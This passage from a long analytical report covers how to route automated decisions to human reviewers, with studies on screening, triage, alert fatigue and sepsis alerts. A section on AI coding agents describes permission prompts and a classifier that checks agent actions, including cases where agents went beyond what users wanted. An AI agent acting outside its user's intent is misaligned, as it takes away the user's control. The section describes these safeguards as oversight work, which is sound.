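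The researchers used these measurements to predict the accuracy of different arrangements. People judging every statement without the model would get 67.3% right, the model alone 73.3%, and people judging every statement with the model's estimate 73.5%. If the model handled the confident cases and people judged only the middle band, accuracy would rise to 75.1%, or 74.8% if people did not see the estimates. A second experiment tested all of these arrangements except the model alone, and each result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. Showing people only the middle band is slightly more accurate than showing them everything.

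These figures weight both kinds of error equally and leave out the time people spend reviewing. A band from 0.33 to 0.69 would exclude almost all of the negative results in the running example, because even the top hundred have only a 4% chance of being positive. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the band must be lower. If catching a positive case is worth ten hours of a reviewer's time, the band's lower edge would be near 0.01.

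Ranking cases under a review budget keeps the workload constant, whereas a fixed threshold lets it vary to keep the standard constant. The reviewer starts with the highest-scoring case and stops when her hours run out. The scores only have to put cases in the right order; they don't have to be accurate probabilities. If some cases take longer to read or would do more harm if missed, the designer should rank them by expected net benefit per minute of reading. The drawback of ranking is that the standard changes with the number of cases. On a day with twice as many cases, the same 3.3 hours cover a smaller fraction of them, and the reviewer never reaches some cases that she would have read the day before.

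### Disagreement and learned deferral

Another option is to run a second model and send a person the cases on which the two models disagree. Suppose the second model flags three of the five false negatives and 5% of the 995 true negatives. The reviewer receives about 53 cases, needs less than two hours to read them and finds 2.1 errors on average, which is slightly more efficient than reading the top hundred. But these figures assume that the second model makes different mistakes. If both models learned from the same data, they may miss the same five cases, and the reviewer would read about fifty true negatives without finding an error.

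The same method works with a person in place of one model. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result. If the system's score passed a set level, the case went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. Three readings worked better than the usual two. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the system found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). This arrangement can catch human errors, but someone still has to read every mammogram.

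Thresholds, bands and rankings select cases by how uncertain the tool is and ignore whether a person would do better. A blurred scan and an unusual tumour may get the same score, but if the reviewer can't interpret the blurred scan, sending it to her wastes her time. Learned deferral tries to account for what the reviewer can do. The designer trains the system on cases with known answers and records of what people decided, so that it learns both to classify cases and to recognise the ones a person is more likely to get right. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag's 2020 paper is a standard reference.

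Training a deferral rule requires many human decisions on cases with known answers, and organisations have few examples of false negatives. Agarwal and colleagues also object that earlier work on such systems, including Mozannar and Sontag's, assumes that people's accuracy stays the same whichever cases they receive. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on statements that the model rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. People may also change what they expect when a system starts to send them only difficult cases. A deferral rule trained on their earlier decisions can then mispredict later ones.

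### When a shortlist beats the full list

A shortlist can help the reviewer by removing cases that would have misled her, but she cannot choose a case it leaves out. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, worked out when the benefit is larger than the loss. In their model, an algorithm with an imperfect ranking of n items shows its top k to a person, who picks one using her own imperfect ranking. If k is 1, the algorithm decides alone, and if k equals n, the person does.

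Their main results use the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes exponentially less likely with each pair of items in the wrong order. They prove that if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and make independent errors, a person choosing from the algorithm's shortlist of two picks the best item more often than either would alone. For example, with three items, if each alone would pick the best one 66.5% of the time, together they pick it 69.3% of the time. The algorithm sometimes removes a poor item that the person would have chosen, and the person can correct the order of the two that remain.

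A person choosing from an algorithm's shortlist may not improve on the algorithm's choice if its ranking influences her, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the extreme case, she takes the ranking as the truth and departs from it only by chance. Her departures then add errors without adding information, so the two together do worse than the algorithm alone, however long the shortlist. In the example with three items, they pick the best one only 55% of the time. In simulations with weaker anchoring, a shortlist could still help if the influence was slight or the list was short.

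The benefit of combining a person with an algorithm also depends on how accurate each is. With three items and a shortlist of two, a person can gain from working with an algorithm that is moderately less accurate than she is. If the algorithm is more accurate, adding the person improves on the algorithm alone only when the difference is very small. In a summary for general readers, Donahue (2023) points out that algorithms already outperform people in many places where organisations use them, so it may be hard for the two together to do better than the algorithm there.

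The theory fits a hiring manager who has 500 applications, time for ten interviews and one post to fill. A reviewer of negative results wants to find all five errors, not the single best item, so the percentages do not apply to her task. The condition about independence still seems relevant. A list of the hundred highest-scoring negatives is most useful if the reviewer judges the cases on evidence the tool did not use, and least useful if she mostly defers to the tool's label.

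### Errors with low scores

All of these methods can miss a confident error, meaning a positive case that the tool scores very low. A threshold or a band leaves it out, and a ranking places it near the bottom. A second model helps only if it flags the case, and learned deferral helps only if past records show that people catch cases of that kind. In the running example, the confident error is the fifth false negative, somewhere among the other 900. Reading further down the list is a very slow way to find it, so the usual remedy is to audit a random sample of the unread results.

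Breast screening gives some idea of how common such cases are. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports on a system that scored past mammograms from 1 to 10. It gave a 10 to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to 40.0% of interval cancers, which are found after a negative screening. A better model doesn't necessarily close this gap. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of one system gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%.

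Some interval cancers had low scores because they were too small to see at the time or had not yet developed, so those scores are not the tool's mistake. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. The low-scoring cancers therefore include many that no reader of the same image could have caught.

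### Leaving the negatives unread

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, simulated a clinic in which specialists read only the images that an AI tool flagged and every other image counted as negative. They used 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul, which three retina specialists had labelled separately without seeing the tool's results. The researchers judged each specialist against the other two and left out images on which those two disagreed.

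| | Diabetic retinopathy | Retinal vein occlusion | Age-related macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images still read | 7.3–8.0% | 11.7–11.9% | 13.5–16.8% |
| Positives found, reading every image | 91.7% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Positives found, reading flagged images only | 88.4% | 98.1% | 84.5% |
| Positives all three specialists recognised but the tool dismissed | 15 of 417 | 0 of 305 | 8 of 552 |

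The last row follows from the percentages and case counts that Park and colleagues give for each specialist. For diabetic retinopathy, the tool dismissed 3.6% of the images that all three specialists had called positive. The designers had set the threshold on a separate set of images, aiming to miss only 1% of positives. A designer therefore cannot assume that a threshold will miss the same share of positives in a new clinic. People could see what the tool missed, since three specialists had independently called each of these images positive.

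Reading fewer images also prevented false alarms. When one specialist read every image for macular degeneration, they wrongly flagged about 470 of the 5,921 negative ones. The tool's filter removed half of these false alarms but also lost eight positives, and overall accuracy rose from 92.6% to 96.1%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary referral.

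The simulation is probably too simple because the specialists read the images in their original mix. In a real clinic with this filter, at least four in five of the images left to check for diabetic retinopathy would be positive. Readers might become much less strict with such a queue, and the data cannot show by how much. The filter also saves less work when the clinic looks for all three diseases together, because specialists then read 28–30% of the images. Nobody would check the rest for glaucoma or other conditions the tool isn't meant to detect. At least one author is affiliated with VUNO, the company that makes the tool.

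#### Chest X-rays

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed eleven studies of tools that pick out normal chest X-rays so that no radiologist has to read them. The review's counts, most of which Vasilev and colleagues reconstructed from published accuracy figures, make it possible to calculate how many of the unread films were abnormal. Five of the studies show how much the answer varies:

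| Setting | Abnormal films | Films left unread | False omission rate | Share of abnormal films missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 33% |
| Visa centres, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Health screening, South Korea | 11% | 42.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Hospitals, Netherlands | 13% | 53.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 72% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |

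(The review lists 28% of the Danish films as sorted automatically, but that is the share of normal films. Its own counts give 8.5% of all films.)

The Indian study did better than the Danish study on the false omission rate, which is the share of unread films that are abnormal, but worse on the share of abnormal films missed. In India, only one unread film in a thousand was abnormal, but the tool missed a third of the abnormal films. In Denmark, one unread film in thirteen was abnormal, but the tool missed fewer than one abnormal film in a hundred. The false omission rate depends so heavily on prevalence that a designer cannot use it alone to decide whether to leave the negatives unread.

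Vasilev and colleagues' conclusion that such tools are ready for clinical practice seems premature. They rated five of the eleven studies as having a high risk of bias, including the Indian, Emirati and Danish ones. They found only one large study under real working conditions, a Russian one in which the tool sorted 54.8% of 575,549 films without a radiologist. The review's table lists 290 missed abnormal films and no false positives for this study, but only because it assumes that every film the tool did not clear was abnormal. This would make 45% of the films abnormal in a general population, while the review puts the usual range at 1% to 20%. If most of the uncleared films were normal, the share of abnormal films missed would be higher than the reported 0.1%.

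### Reading some cases once and others twice

An organisation can also read every case but vary the effort it spends on each. Sweden's MASAI trial tested this with 105,934 women who came for breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that the second reading adds only 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 second readings. The rule for choosing cases also applies to second readings, with p as the chance that the woman has a cancer the first reader missed.

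In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total. For scores of 8 and above, radiologists could turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas after reading the images without them. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was obviously harmless. The other group had the standard two readings without AI.

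*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers from two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are the closest thing to a count of false negatives, because they are cancers that nobody found at screening.

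| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant rise in false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. The result rules out an increase of that size but does not establish a decrease. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents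 the 12% difference as a benefit of the AI system, but the difference amounts to eleven cancers and could easily be due to chance.

The trial supports reading low-scoring cases once, but not leaving them unread. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, screening might have missed the other 10–13%.

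The trial also cannot show which part of the arrangement raised the number of cancers found. Removing a second reading should, if anything, lower that number, so the increase probably came from the marks, the visible risk scores or the instruction about the top 1%. The radiologists were mostly experienced, and the trial used only one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

The larger share of cancers found at screening may also overstate the benefit. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, a net difference of 65. The trial randomly assigned women to two groups of almost equal size, so both should have started with about the same number of cancers. Many of the extra 65 may be cancers that the next round of screening would have found anyway, in which case the women gained earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström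 and colleagues found that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. This makes earlier detection of dangerous cancers more plausible, but only later screening rounds can show how many of the 65 are of each kind.

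## Setting how many alerts to raise

When a tool sends flagged cases to reviewers as alerts, the designer who sets the threshold also decides how often reviewers are interrupted and how many of those interruptions are false alarms.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The example tool flags 90% of positive cases and about 5% of negative ones. In the original 1,100 cases, 4.5% were positive, and 45% of the flags were correct. Suppose a hospital runs the same tool on 10,000 cases, of which only 0.5% are positive:

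- True alerts: 50 positive cases × 90% = 45.
- False positives: 9,950 negative cases × 5% = about 498.
- Share of alerts that are true: 45 ÷ 543 = about 8%.

The tool is as good as before, but eleven in twelve of its alerts are now wrong. If p is prevalence, r is recall and q is the share of negative cases that the tool flags, then:

positive predictive value = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × q)

When positive cases are rare, the share of alerts that are true depends far more on how many negatives the tool flags than on how many positives it catches. Catching all 50 positive cases would raise that share only from 8% to 9%. Flagging 0.45% of the negatives instead of 5% would raise it from 8% to 50%.

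*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless event in 100,000, a third of its alerts would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alerts a day, and only 2% of all alerts would be true. Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarm by then. He had no experiments on security staff to support this, so he relied on studies of industrial control rooms, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

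An alert with an 8% chance of being right can still be worth raising, since under the rule for choosing cases, a case can deserve review at 1%. But that rule is based on a fixed chance that the reviewer will catch a positive case. It leaves out the harm done if each extra alert makes her a little less likely to respond properly to the others.

### Overload and desensitisation

Clinicians override most of the alerts in their record systems, dismissing them and carrying on. Alert fatigue is the usual explanation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that people use the term for two mechanisms. One is overload, in which people get more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort, so they overlook the important ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more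 often they see it. Removing useless alerts should help with overload, while desensitisation would call for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

To test both explanations, Ancker and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders, for instance to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

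If overload was to blame, acceptance should have been lower among clinicians who had more work, more complicated work or more uninformative alerts. The researchers could not judge a million alerts one by one. Instead, they measured how many were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had received the same alert for the same patient within a year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats. For reminders, the results were as follows:

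| Difference between clinicians | Difference in acceptance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more visits a year | 1% higher | 0% to 2% higher |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower | 18% to 40% lower |
| Share of repeats 5 points higher | 10% lower | 5% to 14% lower |
| One more type of illness per patient | 51% lower | 77% lower to 3% higher |

Acceptance of reminders fell as the number per visit and the share of repeats rose, but workload had no clear effect. Drug warnings showed a similar but weaker pattern, perhaps because acceptance was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

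If each reminder added to a visit cuts the chance of accepting any one of them by 30%, the total number accepted peaks at three reminders. The median clinician received 3.2 per visit. However, the study compared different clinicians, not the same clinician with more and fewer reminders, and those who received the most may have had patients for whom more of the reminders were irrelevant.

Part of the difference for repeats arises because clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed 88% of its repeats. A clinician who receives more repeats will therefore accept a smaller share of reminders overall, even if she treats new ones exactly as before. This probably does not explain the whole difference, because even if clinicians never accepted a repeat, raising repeats from 26% to 31% of reminders would lower acceptance by 7%, not 10%. However, 7% is within the margin of error.

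Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 followed this pattern, and the researchers suspect acceptance fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

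Six reminders are not many, but the clinicians who received them were already getting thousands of alerts a year. They may have stopped paying attention to alerts in general long before these six. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Some doctors also say they have become desensitised to alerts. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Several described dismissing alerts automatically after a glance at the title or layout. Some had started reading alerts properly again after making a mistake or changing roles, but then went back to dismissing them. Others said they could recognise an alert at a glance and did not feel fatigued.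 Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they make it hard to rule out desensitisation based on evidence from six reminders. There is better evidence for overload from too many alerts at once, and from repeated alerts, than for desensitisation.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Most studies of alert fatigue count overrides. The preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), which has not been peer reviewed, covers 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. On average, clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

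A high override rate does not prove fatigue, because ignoring a useless alert is the right response. A perfect reviewer of the 543 alerts above would find all 45 positive cases and dismiss the other 498 alerts (92%). Someone who dismissed every alert unread would miss all 45 cases, but their override rate would be only eight points higher. A reviewer with the average override rate from the meta-analysis would look more attentive than the perfect reviewer if judged by override rate, but at least 65 of the about 110 alerts she accepted would be false.

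The share of overrides that were mistakes is more useful to know. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues gathered, it ranges from 3.2% to over 90%. A range that wide suggests that the studies differed in which alerts they covered, how strictly they judged overrides, or both. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition of alert fatigue that would let a researcher decide whether it was present. They found one in only one review, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

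Ray and colleagues suggest comparing different types of alert. If people are tired of alerts in general, they should dismiss all types at similar rates, and most of their mistakes should involve the most relevant type. In a study they describe, override rates varied a lot between types, and drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. Clinicians may have underestimated those alerts, in which case explaining the danger more clearly could work better than showing fewer.

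Ray and colleagues propose that future studies measure alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. This seems right in principle, since it distinguishes a tired reviewer from one who sensibly ignores bad alerts. But the measure is untested and hard to apply. Someone has to judge the right response to each alert, and a hospital that has used alerts for ten years no longer has a baseline from before any fatigue set in.

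The evidence from New York is also incomplete by this standard. Ancker and colleagues measured how many alerts clinicians accepted, but not how many they should have accepted, so the drop in acceptance may include many correct dismissals.

### Sepsis alerts

A system with many alerts can fail because it misses many cases, not only because of fatigue. A well-known example is the model that Epic, a maker of electronic health records, released in 2018 to estimate each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A 2021 validation study by Andrew Wong and colleagues drew attention to its weaknesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) repeats the main figures from past research on admitted patients, which found that recall was 33% and the positive predictive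 value was 12% at the usual threshold. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 33, missed 67 and raised false alerts about roughly 240 other patients.

No threshold could have solved both problems. That would have taken a model with a higher d′.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using thresholds that gave a recall of 60%. Of the patients flagged by the new version, 13% to 26% went on to develop sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version did better at every site, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

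| New version, at 60% recall | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for an alert (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

As with the retinal images, a threshold set in one place may miss more cases in another. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

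The last row looks much worse than the second because it counts alerts rather than patients. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can trigger alerts all day. Nurses have to deal with every alert, so a study that counts each patient once can make the system look more tolerable than it is. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on the same 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, with a version of the new model that had not been tuned to local patients. It found six false alerts for every true one when counting each patient once, and 24 when judging the predictions hour by hour.

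One way to reduce alerts is to mute repeats. Wong and colleagues found that silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours substantially reduced the total, although most of the remaining alerts were still false. But Tuttle and colleagues found that muting lowered the model's area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than random guessing. This measure is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Early false alerts are common among patients who later develop sepsis, so muting can silence the alert that would have come at the right time.

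This complicates Ancker and colleagues' advice to cut repeats. A repeated reminder about the same vaccine adds nothing, but a second alert about a patient who is getting worse may contain new information. Muting may be less harmful than the calculation implies, because a nurse who got the first alert might still be watching the patient. It might be safer to mute repeats only while the patient's score stays about the same.

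### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to reduce alerts is to demand a higher score. We can estimate the cost with signal detection theory. The example tool has a d′ of about 2.9, and if its scores follow the two bell curves that the theory assumes, the 10,000 cases give these results:

| Negatives flagged | Recall | True alerts | False positives | Share of alerts that are true | Positive cases missed |
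|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 47.5 | 995 | 5% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 90% | 45 | 498 | 8% | 5 |
| 1% | 73% | 36 | 100 | 27% | 14 |
| 0.5% | 64% | 32 | 50 | 39% | 18 |

Moving from the second row to the third removes four in five false positives but also loses nine true alerts. If the reviewer responds properly to 70% of the true alerts at the lower threshold, she finds 31 or 32 positive cases. She would have to respond properly to 87% of the true alerts at the higher threshold to find as many. An organisation can justify the change on safety grounds only if it expects an improvement that large. Otherwise it is accepting more missed cases to save time, which may still be reasonable.

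*Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes this trade-off at the University of Rochester Medical Center, where a pop-up prompted staff to order infection precautions for patients who might have COVID. The pop-up appeared about 8,200 times a week, but only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the precautions ordered. In February 2023, the hospital began to require two symptoms instead of one to trigger the alert. The number of alerts fell, but the share of patients with precautions also fell, to 14%. There was no comparison group, so other changes during those weeks may have contributed. Still, nothing suggests that staff paid enough extra attention to the remaining alerts to make up for the missing ones.

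### Severity, passive display and role

A designer can rank alerts by severity and interrupt people only for the worst, instead of raising one threshold for everything. O'Sullivan and colleagues list this among the most common remedies for drug alerts. Removing irrelevant alerts clearly saves time, but a lower override rate, the usual evidence for doing so, doesn't show whether people also become more careful. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts, which means the share they heeded doubled from 7% to 14%. Removing half of all alerts would have produced the same change if the pharmacists had heeded the same alerts as before.

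Rochester had more success when it stopped interrupting people. In March 2023, it removed the pop-up from its emergency, inpatient and urgent care areas. When a doctor ordered a COVID test and noted that the patient had symptoms, the system added the precautions to the order automatically unless they were already in place. The share of symptomatic admitted patients with precautions rose to 61%. On average, staff ordered the precautions about a minute before the test instead of 20 minutes after it. Across the whole health system, the alert appeared about 1,450 times a week, a drop of over 80%.

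This is the largest improvement among the remedies here, but the lack of an interruption may not be the main reason. The new design also appeared at the right moment and added the order itself, so the doctor only had to leave it in place. A passive icon that people have to notice and open offers neither advantage. The junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed often failed to notice passive alerts.

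There is little evidence on sending alerts to different people. In Ancker and colleagues' data, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug warnings and physicians accepted 0.2%. This is a weak reason to send the warnings to nurse practitioners, because both rates were very low and the study included only 19 nurse practitioners. They may also have accepted more warnings because they had less training in pharmacology, not because they judged the warnings better. The two groups accepted reminders at similar rates.

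Staff at Rochester complained that the COVID alert appeared to people who were not caring for the patient, so the hospital first tried adding a button labelled "Not on Care Team". The number of alerts went up because the button let people get past the alert but did not turn it off, so it came back when they next opened the chart. Routing has to happen before the alert appears, for instance by checking who is assigned to the patient.

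### Limits on alarm rates

Chemical plants and refineries had the same problem decades ago. When control rooms had physical panels, each alarm needed its own light, wiring and space, so adding one often meant giving up another. Digital control systems made alarms almost free to add. Engineers began to set them by habit at 20% and 80% of a variable's range, and the number of alarms grew until operators could not keep up.

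The industry responded with guidelines that limit how many alarms an operator should receive. The American standard ISA-18.2 treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable and about two every ten minutes as the most an operator can manage. At one alert every ten minutes, the 543 alerts in the example would fill about eleven eight-hour shifts.

A limit of this kind fixes the number of alerts to review, so anyone who wants to add an alarm must again decide which existing one matters less. The limit doesn't determine which alarms to drop, and most alarms can be false even when their number stays within it. It also makes more sense as an average to design for than as an automatic cut-off, because a real emergency may set off many true alarms at once.

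If designers do not reduce the number of alerts, the people who receive them may do it themselves. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable patient monitors. In 30 of them, the effects were mostly negative. Staff in some hospitals switched alarms off or avoided using them because they had found them so tiring before.

### Permission prompts in AI coding agents

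AI coding agents, which write and run code on a user's computer, raise a similar problem outside medicine. Many ask for permission before they take a risky step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's agent, Claude Code, by default asked for approval of every file change and every shell command, which acts directly on the computer. Earlier in 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

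Like an override rate, an approval rate doesn't show how carefully people are reviewing. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what the testers thought was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

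This comes closer to measuring alert fatigue than most of the medical studies do, because the right answer was known and the researchers could compare early prompts with late ones. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, some of the drop came from the change in who was being tested rather than from growing fatigue. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

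In auto mode, a separate model checks each risky action. If it blocks one, the agent usually has to find a safer way to continue, and the user is involved only if the agent asks or after repeated blocks. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Even at that rate, most blocks could be false positives if dangerous actions are rare enough, but the agent does most of the extra work they create. Hospitals can rarely route alerts this way, because a person usually has to dismiss a false alert about a patient.

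The check missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off with the check, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Few users seem to review every action carefully. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

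Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, or their errors may be easier to see. But a plan also replaces dozens of trivial decisions with one substantial one, which the user makes before the work starts rather than in the middle of it.

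## Deciding what to show beside each case

The reviewer sees other items on the screen beside each case, such as the tool's verdict, a score, the reasons for the score, or more facts about the case. Once the designer has chosen these items, the reviewer has to read them hundreds of times. Even an item that takes a second to read, especially the verdict, can do harm by changing how she looks at the case itself.

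### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast radiologists were using computer-aided detection (CAD) programs long before the current generation of AI. These programs look for suspicious features in a mammogram and put a conspicuous mark over each one. Their main purpose was to help radiologists find more cancers, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved such programs for radiology.

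*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes mixed results for computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks possible cancers on mammograms. In a large comparison across many screening centres, Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists read digital mammograms no better with the marks than without them. Taylor and Potts pooled earlier studies and found no significant difference in cancers detected between one radiologist with CAD and two radiologists without it, but the screening programmes they compared differed.

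Older programs may not have been accurate enough. But Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that a trial can also find no benefit because a tool delivers good advice in an unhelpful way. Two obvious drawbacks of the marks were that they covered part of the tissue and attracted attention automatically. In an experiment by Kunar and Watson, the marks still affected the searches of people who had been told to ignore them.

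### A message on every case or only on suspected cancers

Patterson and Kunar tested whether a short written message beside the image would avoid these problems. They ran four experiments with 152 non-specialists. Participants first practised until they judged at least 70% of a training set correctly. Each then judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancerous mass that the researchers had copied from another image.

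The aid gave a positive message on 20 of the 30 cancers and on 90 of the 270 normal mammograms, so it was right 67% of the time. Participants knew that it made mistakes, but not how many, and they got no feedback on their answers. The experiments differed only in the messages:

| Experiment | Participants | Message on suspected cancers | Message on all other mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
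| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers when every mammogram carried a message than when only suspected cancers did (p = 0.007). False alarms did not differ reliably, so the negative messages had no measurable benefit to offset the missed cancers. As with the low-prevalence effect, the change was mainly in how much evidence people required before calling a mammogram positive. They required more for unflagged mammograms than for flagged ones, and this difference was larger when every image carried a message. Their overall ability to tell images with cancer from those without (d′) did not differ reliably.

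Patterson and Kunar recommend that clinics test the first version, because it led to the fewest misses. There are several reasons to be cautious about this:

- The participants were novices who saw one image at a time, and one mammogram in ten showed a cancer. In real screening, the figure is below one in a hundred.
- Each version had its own group of people in a separate experiment, so some of the difference may come from who took part.
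- No group worked without the aid. The results rank four ways of showing a verdict, but they cannot tell a designer whether any of them is better than showing none.

In the second experiment, people missed more of the cancers that the aid had flagged than of those it had not. This is the opposite of over-reliance, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain it. That experiment supplies half of the data on messages shown only for suspected cancers, so whatever caused the result may have exaggerated the finding that messages on every case make people rely more on the aid. It casts less doubt on the finding about total misses, because extra misses in the second experiment should have made the difference smaller.

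The recommended wording is also inaccurate. Of the 110 mammograms marked "Cancer Present", 90 showed no cancer. In the running example, the same message would be wrong for 55 of the 100 flagged cases. A phrase such as "flagged for review" would be definite and true, though Patterson and Kunar did not test one like it.

It seems safer to leave the word "negative" off the thousand unflagged cases. The evidence for this is modest, but the label doesn't help the reviewer find the five errors among them.

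### Why people follow a wrong verdict

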